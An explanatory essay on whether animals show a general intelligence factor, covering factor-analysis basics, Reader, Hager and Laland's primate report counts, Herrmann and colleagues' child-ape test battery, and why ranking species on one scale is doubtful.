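# Evidence for a general intelligence factor in animals and what it means for ranking minds

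## What a general factor is and what a ranking would need

Comparative psychologists study animal minds by setting puzzles, such as finding food under a cup that has moved, reaching around a barrier, or dropping a rule that has stopped working. Animals that do well on one test often do well on others, and some species seem to do better than others on many kinds of task. If both patterns are real, can minds be ranked in a single order from less to more intelligent?

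Researchers summarise both patterns with a "general factor", a statistic that psychologists first developed for human mental tests. Three works have shaped the argument over what it means in animals. Herrmann and colleagues tested children, chimpanzees and orangutans on the same tasks in 2007. Reader, Hager and Laland compared primate species in 2011. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence from rodents, primates and birds, and prompted a set of replies.

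### The positive manifold

The statistic goes back to Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Spearman compared boys' places in Classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school with their musical talent and with how small a difference in pitch they could detect. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for scores that show no tendency to rise or fall together, and all of Spearman's were positive. Pitch discrimination correlated at 0.66 with Classics and at 0.45 with mathematics. Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40).

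When people take a battery of cognitive tests, their scores on the different tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairwise correlations were positive. Across a wide range of human tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). For other animals, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) pooled 555 correlations and found a much lower average of 0.185.

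Spearman took a correlation beyond chance between two sets of scores as a sign of "something common" to both, much as two people's wealth rises and falls together if both own shares in the same stock. He left the question of what the common thing was psychologically for later.

### How a factor comes out of the correlations

The model behind a general factor fits on one line:

score = loading × factor + remainder

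The factor is one number for each individual, or for each species, that best summarises its scores on many correlated tests. A test's loading is the correlation between that test and the factor. The remainder covers everything else that affected the score, such as luck or a skill that only this test requires. If all scores are expressed in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, an individual one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on a test with a loading of 0.8, plus or minus the remainder.

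If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter of a psychometrics textbook, works through six imaginary tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The two tests with the highest loadings correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the two with the lowest at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A researcher has only the correlations and must find loadings that would reproduce them. One common method is to guess how much of each test's variation the factor accounts for, compute loadings from that guess, use the loadings to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

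Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in scores on that test that the factor accounts for. Averaging the squares over the battery gives the variance explained, which is 45% for the six imaginary tests. Burkart and colleagues report that it is typically around 40% in people. The rest of the variance is partly due to narrower factors that only some tests share and partly specific to single tests.

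Many animal studies compute a principal component instead of a factor. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible. It describes the scores, whereas a factor is a supposed cause of them. The two also explain different percentages of the variance. For the same six tests, the first component explains 52%, because it includes variation specific to each test as well as variation the tests share.

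### Why a percentage alone proves little

Suppose that *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, some number above zero. No test is special, so the first principal component weights them all equally. Each standardised test has a variance of 1 (variance is the standard deviation squared), so the battery has a total of *k*. The component has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*: 1 from each test's perfect correlation with itself, plus *r* for each of its *k* − 1 partners. The share explained is therefore

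(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, which equals *r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*.

The second form shows what is going on. A true general factor would explain *r*, since every loading would be the square root of *r*. The extra (1 − *r*)/*k* is private variation that the component sweeps up, and it shrinks as the battery grows. For five tests:

| Correlation between every pair of tests | First component explains | General factor explains |
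|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 10% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 18.5% |
| 0.5625 | 65% | 56% |

The first principal component of five tests accounts for at least 20% of the variance, even if the tests have nothing in common. For unrelated tests, the figure is higher in small samples because some tests will correlate by chance. Careful researchers therefore compare their result with results from random data of the same size, a procedure called parallel analysis.

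The row for 0.185, the average correlation among animal tests, has a component that accounts for 35% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues report 30% to 40% for g in rodents, mostly from batteries of about this size, and note that this resembles the human figure. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because even correlations this low can produce a similar percentage. Burkart and colleagues also argue that a low percentage doesn't disprove a general ability, since a mind might combine a real general ability with many specialised ones, and the general ability would then account for only a little of the variation.

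### Within a species and between species

Burkart and colleagues reserve g for the general factor computed from differences between individuals of one species. For example, researchers could give five learning tasks to sixty mice and compute g from the correlations between task scores across the mice. G is the general factor computed from differences between species averages. To compute it, researchers could give each of sixty primate species one score for tool use, one for learning from others and so on, then correlate those scores across species.

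A general factor across species (G) doesn't imply one within a species (g), or vice versa. If three species average 20, 40 and 60 on a memory test and have the same averages on a tool test, the two tests correlate perfectly across species. Yet within each species, the animals with better memories may be no better with tools than the rest, which gives a perfect G and no g. If instead all three species average 50 on both tests, but the animals with better memories in each species are also better with tools, there is g without G.

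Something like the three-species case could easily happen. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, point out that species may differ in some other variable, such as motivation, that raises or lowers all of a species' scores together but has no such effect among individuals. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, cites the same problem as a reason to test many animals of one species. Burkart and colleagues suspect that G without g mostly reflects samples too small to reveal g. They add that g without G can arise when the species compared differ so little in general ability that their specialities obscure the difference.

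Both numbers also depend on differences between individuals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls g "populational", meaning that it describes a sample and doesn't measure how general any one individual's abilities are. If every chimpanzee had the same abilities, researchers would find no g in chimpanzees, however versatile each one was.

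### Three claims that share a name

"General intelligence" can stand for any of these:

- Scores on different tests correlate.
- One ability causes the correlation.
- That ability puts all minds, of whatever species, in order.

Correlations between test scores are not enough to show that animals have a single domain-general ability, which is one they can use on many kinds of problems. The alternative is that they have separate mental machinery for different domains, which are classes of problems such as spatial or social ones. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places but no matching advantage elsewhere. A digging wasp measures its burrow in what looks like a sensible series of steps, but if someone interrupts it, it has to begin the whole series again.

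In people, the case for a single general ability rests on much more than correlated test scores. Human g correlates with brain size and, at 0.72 on average, with working memory (holding information in mind while using it), and it predicts school results and job performance. Even so, some models produce positive correlations among all the tests (the positive manifold) without a single underlying ability. Researchers have to make the case separately for animals. The dog study *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes its common factor as "only a statistical construct" until it is validated. Völter and colleagues hold that finding a g factor does not settle whether an animal has an all-purpose reasoning ability. Arden and Zietsch (2017) give a similar warning in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

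Spearman had already seen that an outside variable can reverse a correlation. In one small group, the correlation between sensory acuity and intelligence was −0.39, but it became +0.41 when he removed the effect of age. He thought the group was too small to show much beyond this.

Even if a single ability lies behind the scores in each of two species, it might be a different ability in each. This problem arises even among people. Warne and Burningham looked at datasets from non-Western countries and found a single general factor in nearly all of them, with the first factor explaining almost half the variance on average. According to The Psychologist, this does not prove that the factor is the same every time, though that is the obvious explanation. It is a less obvious explanation when the comparison is between species, such as lemurs and gorillas.

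### What a ranking on one axis needs

Any list of species with one number each will sort into an order. The order describes their minds only if three conditions hold.

A ranking needs tests that measure the same thing in the same way in every species, a property called measurement invariance. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) sets out the version that researchers usually check, in which two individuals with the same ability should have the same expected score whichever group they come from. This requires all groups to have equal loadings and equal intercepts, where the intercept is the expected score at a fixed zero point on the ability scale. If the apparatus frightens one species of monkey, its scores drop below those of equally able monkeys of another species, and the intercepts differ. If one species solves a maze by memory and another by smell, the loadings probably differ too.

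Animal researchers call the frightened-monkey problem one of "contextual variables", the psychologist Euan Macphail's term for differences in perception, motivation and other factors that can be mistaken for differences in intelligence. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) argue that such variables account for all the apparent differences in kind between the minds of nonhuman vertebrates, though they accept differences of degree.

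Equal loadings and intercepts are enough for comparing group averages, but not for comparing one chimpanzee with one child. Sočan shows that the same total score can indicate different levels of ability in members of different groups, unless the groups also have the same average ability and the test is equally reliable in both. Every score contains some luck, and a high score is more likely to be lucky when it comes from a member of a low-scoring group. The distortion can be small if the test is highly reliable in both groups.

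A ranking also has to hold when the tests change. Suppose species A scores 80 on spatial tasks and 40 on social ones, while species B scores 50 and 60. On a battery of three spatial tasks and one social task, A averages 70 and B averages 52.5. On a battery of one spatial task and three social ones, B leads by 57.5 to 50, although the animals are the same. Spearman believed his general result had "nothing to do with the procedure selected" for testing, and a ranking of species would need the same independence. Völter and colleagues complain that researchers looking for g often give little justification for their choice of tasks, and that a battery heavy in learning or spatial tasks limits what anyone can conclude.

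Last, the gaps between species on G have to be large compared with their separate strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that in the one-line model, tests have a loading of 0.75, as in the bottom row of the table, and the remainders follow a bell curve. If two species differ by half a standard deviation on G, the higher one should do better on about 66% of tests, so knowing which species is more intelligent would be little help in predicting how they compare on any particular problem. If they differ by two standard deviations, the higher one should do better on about 95%.

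G can explain a high percentage of the variance even when the gaps between neighbours on the list are small. Burkart and colleagues note that the percentage rises with the variety of the sample, so twenty primate species ranging from great apes to prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) will give a higher figure than twenty species of one genus. A few big differences between major groups could account for most of the variance G explains, while the order within each group stayed close to arbitrary.

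## Reader, Hager and Laland's 2011 comparison of primate species

Experiments on primates usually cover only a few species, and a test that suits one species may be unfair to another. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted published reports of flexible behaviour in each species instead of running experiments. They assumed that how often a species shows such behaviour reflects its cognitive abilities.

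Reader and Laland had tried the method in 2002, using reports of innovation, learning from others and tool use in 116 species. Burkart and colleagues report that species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many of the others, with r² values of around 0.4, meaning that two measures shared about 40% of their variation. All three also correlated with brain size.

### Counting reports

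For the 2011 study, the team searched over 4,000 articles from a 75-year period, mostly in four primate journals, using keywords such as "novel" and "traditional". They counted reports of four behaviours:

- innovation, or finding a new solution to a problem
- social learning, or picking up skills and information from others
- tool use
- extractive foraging, or getting at food that is hidden or embedded in something

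They took counts of a fifth, tactical deception, from a 1990 compilation. Sixty-two species had at least one report of some kind.

A report of a monkey inventing a tool could count as both innovation and tool use, which would make the two measures correlate automatically. Reader and colleagues therefore dropped reports that fitted more than one category. They made an exception for social learning, because the animal that copies a behaviour is not the one that invented it. The overlap between innovation and tool use was large. Navarrete, Reader and colleagues re-examined the innovation reports in *The coevolution of innovation and technical intelligence in primates* (2016) and found that 264 of the 584 involved tools.

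Primatologists also write far more about some species than others, and a species with more papers tends to have more reports of everything. To correct for this, Reader and colleagues took the number of papers on each species from the Zoological Record, an index of the zoological literature, for 1993 to 2001. They then fitted a line relating reports to papers and scored each species by how far it lay above or below the line.

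### One main component

All ten correlations between the corrected counts were positive, from 0.51 (innovation with tactical deception) to 0.74 (tool use with extractive foraging). The first principal component explained 65% of the variance, compared with the 20% it would explain if the five measures were uncorrelated. Reader and colleagues call this component "primate gS", and it is a G because it comes from differences between species.

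Another analysis, of 44 species, added three facts about how each species lives. If the component merely reflected a varied diet or life in large groups, these should have loaded heavily on it too. Instead they mostly formed a component of their own:

| Measure | Five measures: loading on the only component | Eight measures: loading on the main component | Eight measures: loading on the other component |
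|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Extractive foraging | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Social learning | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Innovation | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Tactical deception | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Diet breadth | – | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Percentage of fruit in diet | – | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Group size | – | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Variance explained | 65% | 47% | 16% |

Factor analysis gave equivalent results, as did repeating the analysis without the great apes, which observers may be more willing to credit with clever behaviour. Pooling species by genus, to reduce error in the data on little-studied species, raised the figure to 75%.

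But related species are not independent evidence. If an ancestral macaque happened to be both good with tools and quick to learn from others, a dozen descendant species could inherit both traits, and one coincidence would be counted a dozen times. Reader and colleagues corrected for this with independent contrasts, which replace the species' scores with the differences between the two branches at each fork of the family tree. The component then explained 53% of the variance. Tool use, social learning and extractive foraging still had loadings of 0.76 to 0.84, but innovation fell to 0.66 and deception to 0.55. When the team added diet and group size, deception loaded about equally on the main component and on another that rose with group size. They warn against giving this split much weight because it didn't appear in their other analyses.

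### Which lineages scored high

Nonhuman apes averaged 1.55 on the component. Old World monkeys (those of Africa and Asia) averaged −0.02, New World monkeys (those of the Americas) −0.26, and prosimians −0.48. Only the gaps between apes and the other groups were statistically significant. The data included just eight prosimian species, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between prosimians and monkeys.

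High scores appeared in four places on the primate family tree, among apes, macaques, baboons and capuchins. Reader and colleagues infer that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times. It could instead have evolved once in the common ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys and then been lost in many of their descendants, but that would require more evolutionary changes.

Reader, Hager and Laland conclude that their results conflict with a *scala naturae*, the idea of nature as a ladder with humans at the top. Capuchins scored high even though they are New World monkeys, which are less closely related to humans than Old World monkeys are. This is evidence against ranking species by how closely they are related to us, but it doesn't settle whether species can be ranked by their scores.

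### Brains and laboratory tests

A component built from published reports might measure many things besides ability, so the team compared it with brain size. The component had an r² of 0.55 with the volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and 0.35 with the ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain. With independent contrasts, these fell to 0.19 and 0.27. Another measure, the size of the neocortex relative to that expected for a brain of that size, had no relationship with the component. Reader and colleagues consider this measure poor because the parts of the brain it uses for comparison may have evolved together with the neocortex.

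The relationships with brain size also weakened when Reader, Hager and Laland removed the effect of body mass, and later work cast more doubt on them. Street, Navarrete and colleagues, including Reader and Laland, reported in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (2017) that brain size and reliance on culture had evolved together with sociality and long life. They then found a data-entry error in the body masses. After fixing it, they reported in *Correction for "Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size in primates"* (2019) that they no longer found support for a positive relationship between social learning and brain size relative to body size, though they still found one between social learning and lifespan. Such reversals are not unusual in this field. *Whatever you want*, a 2019 paper on primate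 brain evolution, calls inconsistent results "the rule, not the exception" in its subtitle.

Laboratory tests are a better check because their results don't depend on how many people watch a species in the wild. The component had an r² of 0.36 with an index of laboratory performance, or 0.23 with independent contrasts. So species that score high on reports tend to do well in experiments, but each measure leaves more than half of the variation in the other unexplained.

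The index came from Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*. They collected experiments on nine kinds of problem, none of them social. In one, an animal has to pick the string that is tied to food from several that cross. In another, it has to remember where it saw food hidden. They pooled experiments only if the procedures were nearly identical, which gave 30 separate rankings covering 24 genera. Their model was:

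performance = general ability of the genus + special aptitude for that kind of problem + error

The model correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85%, with or without the middle term. If genera had specialities, including that term would have improved the predictions. Burkart and colleagues describe the result both as 85% of species rankings and as 85% of the variance, but it is a success rate for pairs of genera. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, and Deaner and colleagues scored the model on the same results they had fitted it to.

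Great apes outperformed every other group, and no other difference between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both studies therefore rank great apes (or, in Reader and colleagues' case, apes in general) above a large group of other primates, but their results differ for some of the others. Spider monkeys stood out among New World monkeys in the laboratory, but Reader and colleagues' four high-scoring lineages include capuchins and not spider monkeys. The four also include baboons, which in Deaner and colleagues' data ranked second, behind orangutans, in one memory test but tenth in a string-pulling test.

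Deaner and colleagues doubt that eyesight or nimble fingers explain the apes' lead. Macaques see about as well as apes but did worse in most of the experiments, and in many tasks nearly all the animals had mastered uncovering the food before testing began. Macaques beat all three genera of great apes in one experiment, but it used plexiglass bins, which were later found to distract some species. The researchers concede that several separate abilities could produce the same results if they evolved together. They also call the notion of ranking species on one scale of intelligence "flawed", even though they think some species have better general abilities than others.

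### Other estimates of G

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis's *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (2014) is often cited alongside these studies. It used data on 69 species and found a single factor that explained about 62% of the variance. But four of its five counts came from Reader and colleagues' database, and the fifth came from the same compilation of deception reports that they had used, so the 62% is not independent confirmation of the 65%.

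Their new claim was that behaviours with higher loadings differ more between species and have evolved faster, but this trend rests on only five behaviours. They presented it as an extension of a contested claim about differences in IQ scores between human populations. *Convergence between G and g in three monkey species* (Woodley of Menie and Peñaherrera-Aguirre, 2022), a later study that shares one author, compared capuchins, spider monkeys and long-tailed macaques on 16 measures. In general, the differences between species were not strongly related to the loadings, but the relationship grew stronger as the researchers discarded the tests on which scores varied least.

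Burkart and colleagues also compared G with results from self-control experiments that Evan MacLean and colleagues published in 2014, and found an adjusted r² of 0.66. Self-control means holding back an obvious response that doesn't work. The relationship is strong, but it may not be entirely separate evidence, because some laboratory tasks also require an animal to suppress a habit. One example is reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice switches. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, absolute brain size predicted self-control in a comparison of mammals and birds, but group size did not.

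The main contrary result is a 2012 study by Amici and colleagues, which Burkart and colleagues summarise. It combined the results of 99 animals from seven species (the four great apes, long-tailed macaques, spider monkeys and capuchins) on 17 tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks in advance into four domains, including memory and inhibition, and found neither G nor g. Species and domain accounted for most of the variance.

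Burkart and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The 99 animals count as a sample of only seven when looking for G, because they come from seven species. The analysis also used individual scores, which contain more noise than species averages. They also think the seven species differ so little in G that their specialities hide the differences. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are more inclined to extract hidden food than gorillas and bonobos, which would help them on some tasks but not others.

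Seven species is certainly a small sample. The claim that they are close in G is harder to accept, because the sample included both great apes and monkeys, and Deaner and colleagues found their clearest gap between those two groups. If the explanation is right and specialities can hide G among apes and three well-studied monkeys, then G won't be much use for predicting how those species compare on a particular task.

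### Objections to counting reports

In a reply to Burkart and colleagues' review, Shuker and colleagues objected that the number of reports reflects how many animals people watch. Correcting for the number of papers on each species may not fix this. Suppose tool use and social learning are unrelated, but observers can watch a hundred animals of one species in the open and only glimpse a few of another at night. Each paper on the first species will tend to contain more reports of both behaviours, so the two counts will correlate even after the correction, and a general factor will appear.

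Reader and colleagues had tried to rule out problems of this kind. They got equivalent results when they used five other measures of research effort, and when they removed the least-studied species from their family tree. They also note that species in larger groups, which give observers more animals to watch, did not score higher. Group size is only a rough guide to how many animals observers have watched, but these checks make it unlikely that the whole component is an artefact.

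The scores of individual species are much less reliable. Navarrete and colleagues, using the same database, found that more than 58% of species had fewer than 20 papers in the Zoological Record survey. Only 48 of the 167 species in their main sample had any recorded innovation. One extra report could therefore move a little-studied species far up the ranking.

Huber, another commentator, objected that counting publications is different from proving an ability by experiment. Reader and colleagues concede that much of their social learning data comes from observers who saw a behaviour spread, without any experiment to show that the animals learned it from one another. The counts can also miss abilities that a species has little reason to use. Rooks, for example, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. Reader and colleagues predicted that gorillas, which are not widely observed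 using tools, would also prove capable of it in the right circumstances.

Lefebvre defends the method in *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010). Counts of different behaviours correlate with one another, and there is robust evidence that innovation helps birds and mammals cope with environmental change. This suggests that the counts measure something real, but not that they measure a single ability.

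The objection that diet, group size and tool use vary together is harder to dismiss. Group size had almost no correlation with tool use (−0.05) in the 2011 data, but diet breadth correlated at 0.42 with extractive foraging and 0.44 with social learning. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that most of the social and ecological traits they examined fell on a single component. A species that lives on nuts and buried insects has more reason to extract food and use tools, and its young have more techniques to learn from their elders, so its way of life could raise several of the five counts without any general ability. Removing reports that fit two categories doesn't solve this, because different reports can still reflect the same way of life.

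Two studies suggest that more specific abilities also matter. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013), MacLean, Sandel and colleagues gave 96 animals from six species a social task and a nonsocial task. Species that live in larger groups did better only on the social one. Navarrete and colleagues found that innovation with tools was clearly related to brain size, while the relationship was consistently weaker for innovation without tools. The innovation count, which the 2011 analysis treated as one ability, may therefore combine at least two. Reader and colleagues say they cannot rule out separate abilities that evolved together, and they suspect that primates have both shared general processes and specialised ones.

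### What a 65% component does for a ranking

Even if all these objections failed, a factor that explains 65% of the variance would leave a lot of room for species to differ in other ways. The table below illustrates this, but it is not a result of the study. It extends the earlier example of tests with loadings of 0.75 to all five measures, assuming that the parts of the scores the factor doesn't explain are independent of each other. Two of the gaps are the differences between Reader and colleagues' group averages, treated as numbers of standard deviations.

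| Gap between two species on G | Higher species does better on a given measure | Higher species does better on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (average Old World and New World monkey) | 58% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 12% |
| 1.57 (average ape and Old World monkey) | 90% | 58% |
| 2 | 95% | 76% |

When two species differ in G by half a standard deviation, the one with the lower G will do better on at least one of the five measures 88% of the time. The gap between apes and Old World monkeys is large enough to be useful, though the ape average is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.65.

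Neighbours on a ranked list are much closer together than this. If 62 species follow a bell curve on G, adjacent species near the middle will be about 0.04 standard deviations apart. The higher one would do better on a given measure about 51% of the time, barely above chance.

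## Herrmann and colleagues' 2007 test of children, chimpanzees and orangutans

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to many chimpanzees, orangutans and human children. Reader, Hager and Laland compared dozens of species but left out humans and had no control over the problems their animals faced.

They wanted to decide between two explanations of what sets human minds apart. If humans simply have more general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and so on, children should lead apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. Herrmann and colleagues favoured another explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, in which humans differ from apes chiefly in early, specialised skills for learning from others. Children then use those skills to acquire the rest, from language to arithmetic.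 Before they start school they should be no better than apes at dealing with objects, but already well ahead at dealing with people. (Van Schaik and Burkart's cultural intelligence approach is broader: chances to learn from others favour general ability in many species.)

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The 105 children were two and a half years old, give or take two months, and came from a medium-sized German city. The 106 chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the 32 orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived in a care centre in Indonesia. Each child or ape worked through the battery with a single experimenter for three to five hours, spread over several days.

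Ten of the tasks are physical and six are social. In the tool-use task, the subject has one trial to fetch an out-of-reach reward with a stick. In the social learning task, the experimenter demonstrates the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, such as shaking a reward out of a tube, and then lets the subject try. There are three problems, with one trial each.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
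|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others see or intend) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but children did much better on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the idea that humans differ only in having more general intelligence.

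The tie on physical tasks depends largely on one tool-use trial. Children did better than chimpanzees on four of the ten tasks, including one in which they had to find a reward by the noise it made. Chimpanzees did better on three, and their biggest lead by far was in tool use, where 74% of them succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. Without that trial, children would have led by about 73% to 67%.

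The children's lead on the social tasks is more robust, though its size also depends on the choice of tasks. The overall social score is the average of three groups of tasks, so social learning counts for a third of it even though it has only three trials. Without social learning, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. On one communication task, in which the subject had to point to the cup with the reward, all three species scored between 72% and 74%.

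Guessing also makes it hard to compare the size of the gaps. Animals could get answers right by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Suppose one species knows the answer on 60% of trials and another on 20%, and both guess between two cups the rest of the time. They will score 80% and 60%, so guessing halves the gap between them, though it can't eliminate it.

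Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because children outscored the apes on the causality tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. That ability would help with both physical and social problems, but not with every kind of problem.

### Three species and G

The study compared the species' average profiles and did not run a factor analysis. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik list the results as inconsistent with G, but three species are far too few to establish or refute it. The physical and social averages in the table correlate at 0.56 across the three species. If the two were unrelated and followed bell curves, samples of three species would still give a correlation at least that far from zero about 60% of the time. A principal component analysis would be no better, because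 two components are always enough to describe three species, so the first must explain at least half of the variance.

The results count against a uniform human advantage. A general factor could give children a larger lead on social tasks than on physical ones if the social tasks had higher loadings. But it would not by itself put chimpanzees ahead of children on any task with a positive loading, and chimpanzees were ahead on three. The domain averages are still compatible with a ranking, since children came first or joint first in both domains and orangutans came last in both. The order changes only on individual tasks.

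### Differences between individuals

In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010), Herrmann and colleagues looked for g in the same children and chimpanzees, leaving out the tool-use task. They found no single general factor in either species. Chimpanzees showed two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, while children showed separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks.

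The analysis didn't find g in children, although psychologists have repeatedly found it in people, so it could easily have missed g in chimpanzees too. Burkart and colleagues point out that human intelligence tests rarely include social tasks, and that scores on some tasks in Herrmann's test hardly varied. They admit that the social tasks don't explain why the children's remaining scores split into two factors.

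In *Are there geniuses among the apes* (2012), Herrmann and Call looked for a general factor in 23 apes from four species, using eight nonsocial tasks. They didn't find one either, although some individuals did consistently well or badly. A sample of 23 is too small for this result to be strong evidence against a general factor.

Hopkins and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. They gave 13 of the tasks, slightly modified, to 99 captive chimpanzees and reported a general factor with a heritability of about 0.53, which means genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it. The factor passed a parallel analysis. Burkart and colleagues report that the results held when the team retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later.

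The first component explained only 23.6% of the variance in test scores, so its heritable part comes to about 13%, according to *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* (2014), a post on the blog Language Log. Newspapers left out these figures when they announced that genes determine chimpanzee intelligence. For comparison, the first component of 13 unrelated tests would explain about 8%. If the tests were equally correlated, 23.6% would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.17, close to the 0.185 that is typical of animal studies.

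Heritability doesn't show what the factor is. In the 2007 study, apes that approached new things more quickly did better on the physical tasks. If boldness runs in chimpanzee families, it could contribute to a heritable factor even though it isn't intelligence.

### How similar data can give opposite verdicts

Part of the disagreement comes from the way researchers do the analysis. When they extract more than one factor, they can rotate the factors, which means replacing them with mixtures of the originals. The mixtures reproduce the correlations equally well. Suppose that two spatial tests correlate with each other at 0.52, two social tests do the same, and each spatial test correlates with each social test at 0.20. Either half of this table fits:

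| | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each spatial test | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Each social test | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products recovers the correlation between the tests. For a spatial and a social test, the unrotated factors give 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the rotated factors give 0.71 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.71 = 0.20. The unrotated factors look like a general factor plus a contrast between spatial and social skill, while the rotated factors look like two separate abilities. The correlations alone give no reason to prefer either version.

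Varimax, a common method of rotation, makes each test load heavily on as few factors as possible, so it tends to break up a general factor. For example, in Hopkins and colleagues' chimpanzee data, g seemed to be absent from the varimax solution but was present in the unrotated one. Burkart and colleagues recommend unrotated solutions for studies of g, but these favour g, because the first unrotated component will look general whenever most of the correlations are positive.

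Sorting tasks into domains in advance can also influence the result. In the example above, a researcher's assumption of one spatial and one social ability fits perfectly, provided the two abilities correlate at 0.38. Another researcher can explain that correlation by a general factor underlying both.

How to sort the tasks is debatable. Some researchers class spatial reversal learning as a test of spatial ability and others as a test of inhibition, and two animals may solve the same task in different ways. Herrmann and colleagues in 2010 and Amici and colleagues in 2012 sorted their tasks in advance, and both teams reported no g. Hopkins and colleagues derived their groups from the data, and these didn't entirely match the battery's six groups.

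### Later studies of individual apes

A test can't correlate well with other tests if animals rank very differently each time they take it. If two tasks measure exactly the same ability but each has a retest correlation of only 0.5, they will correlate with each other at about 0.5. For this reason, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested apes of four species repeatedly on five tasks. They concluded in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* that individual apes differ in stable ways.

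Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, tested 48 apes on six tasks over a year and a half and added the same animals' results from other tasks. Performance on the nonsocial tasks was substantially and positively correlated, but performance on the social tasks correlated neither across those tasks nor with performance on the nonsocial ones. The 2007 results had hinted at this, because individuals of all three species who were better at holding back an impulse also did better on physical tasks but not on social ones.

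Apes may have something like g that covers reasoning about objects and quantities but not social problems. The evidence is still thin. The 48 apes came from four species, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between species. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn noted that nobody has built tests specifically to assess the different aspects of ape cognition. The social tasks may therefore not measure a single ability.

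Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *EVApeCognition*, have since released 262 datasets from experiments at one research centre in Leipzig. Of the 81 apes in them, 78 took part in more than one study, so researchers can now correlate many more tasks, though only for a small number of animals. Some researchers still use a single overall score. For example, a 2025 study of chimpanzee brains, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, averaged all 13 of Hopkins and colleagues' tasks, including the social ones.

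### The battery in other species

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) lists ten more primate species and four parrots that have taken all or part of the battery. The primates include bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann, Hare and colleagues found that bonobos did better on theory of mind and chimpanzees did better on tools and physical causality. Ranking one species above the other therefore requires deciding how much each skill should count.

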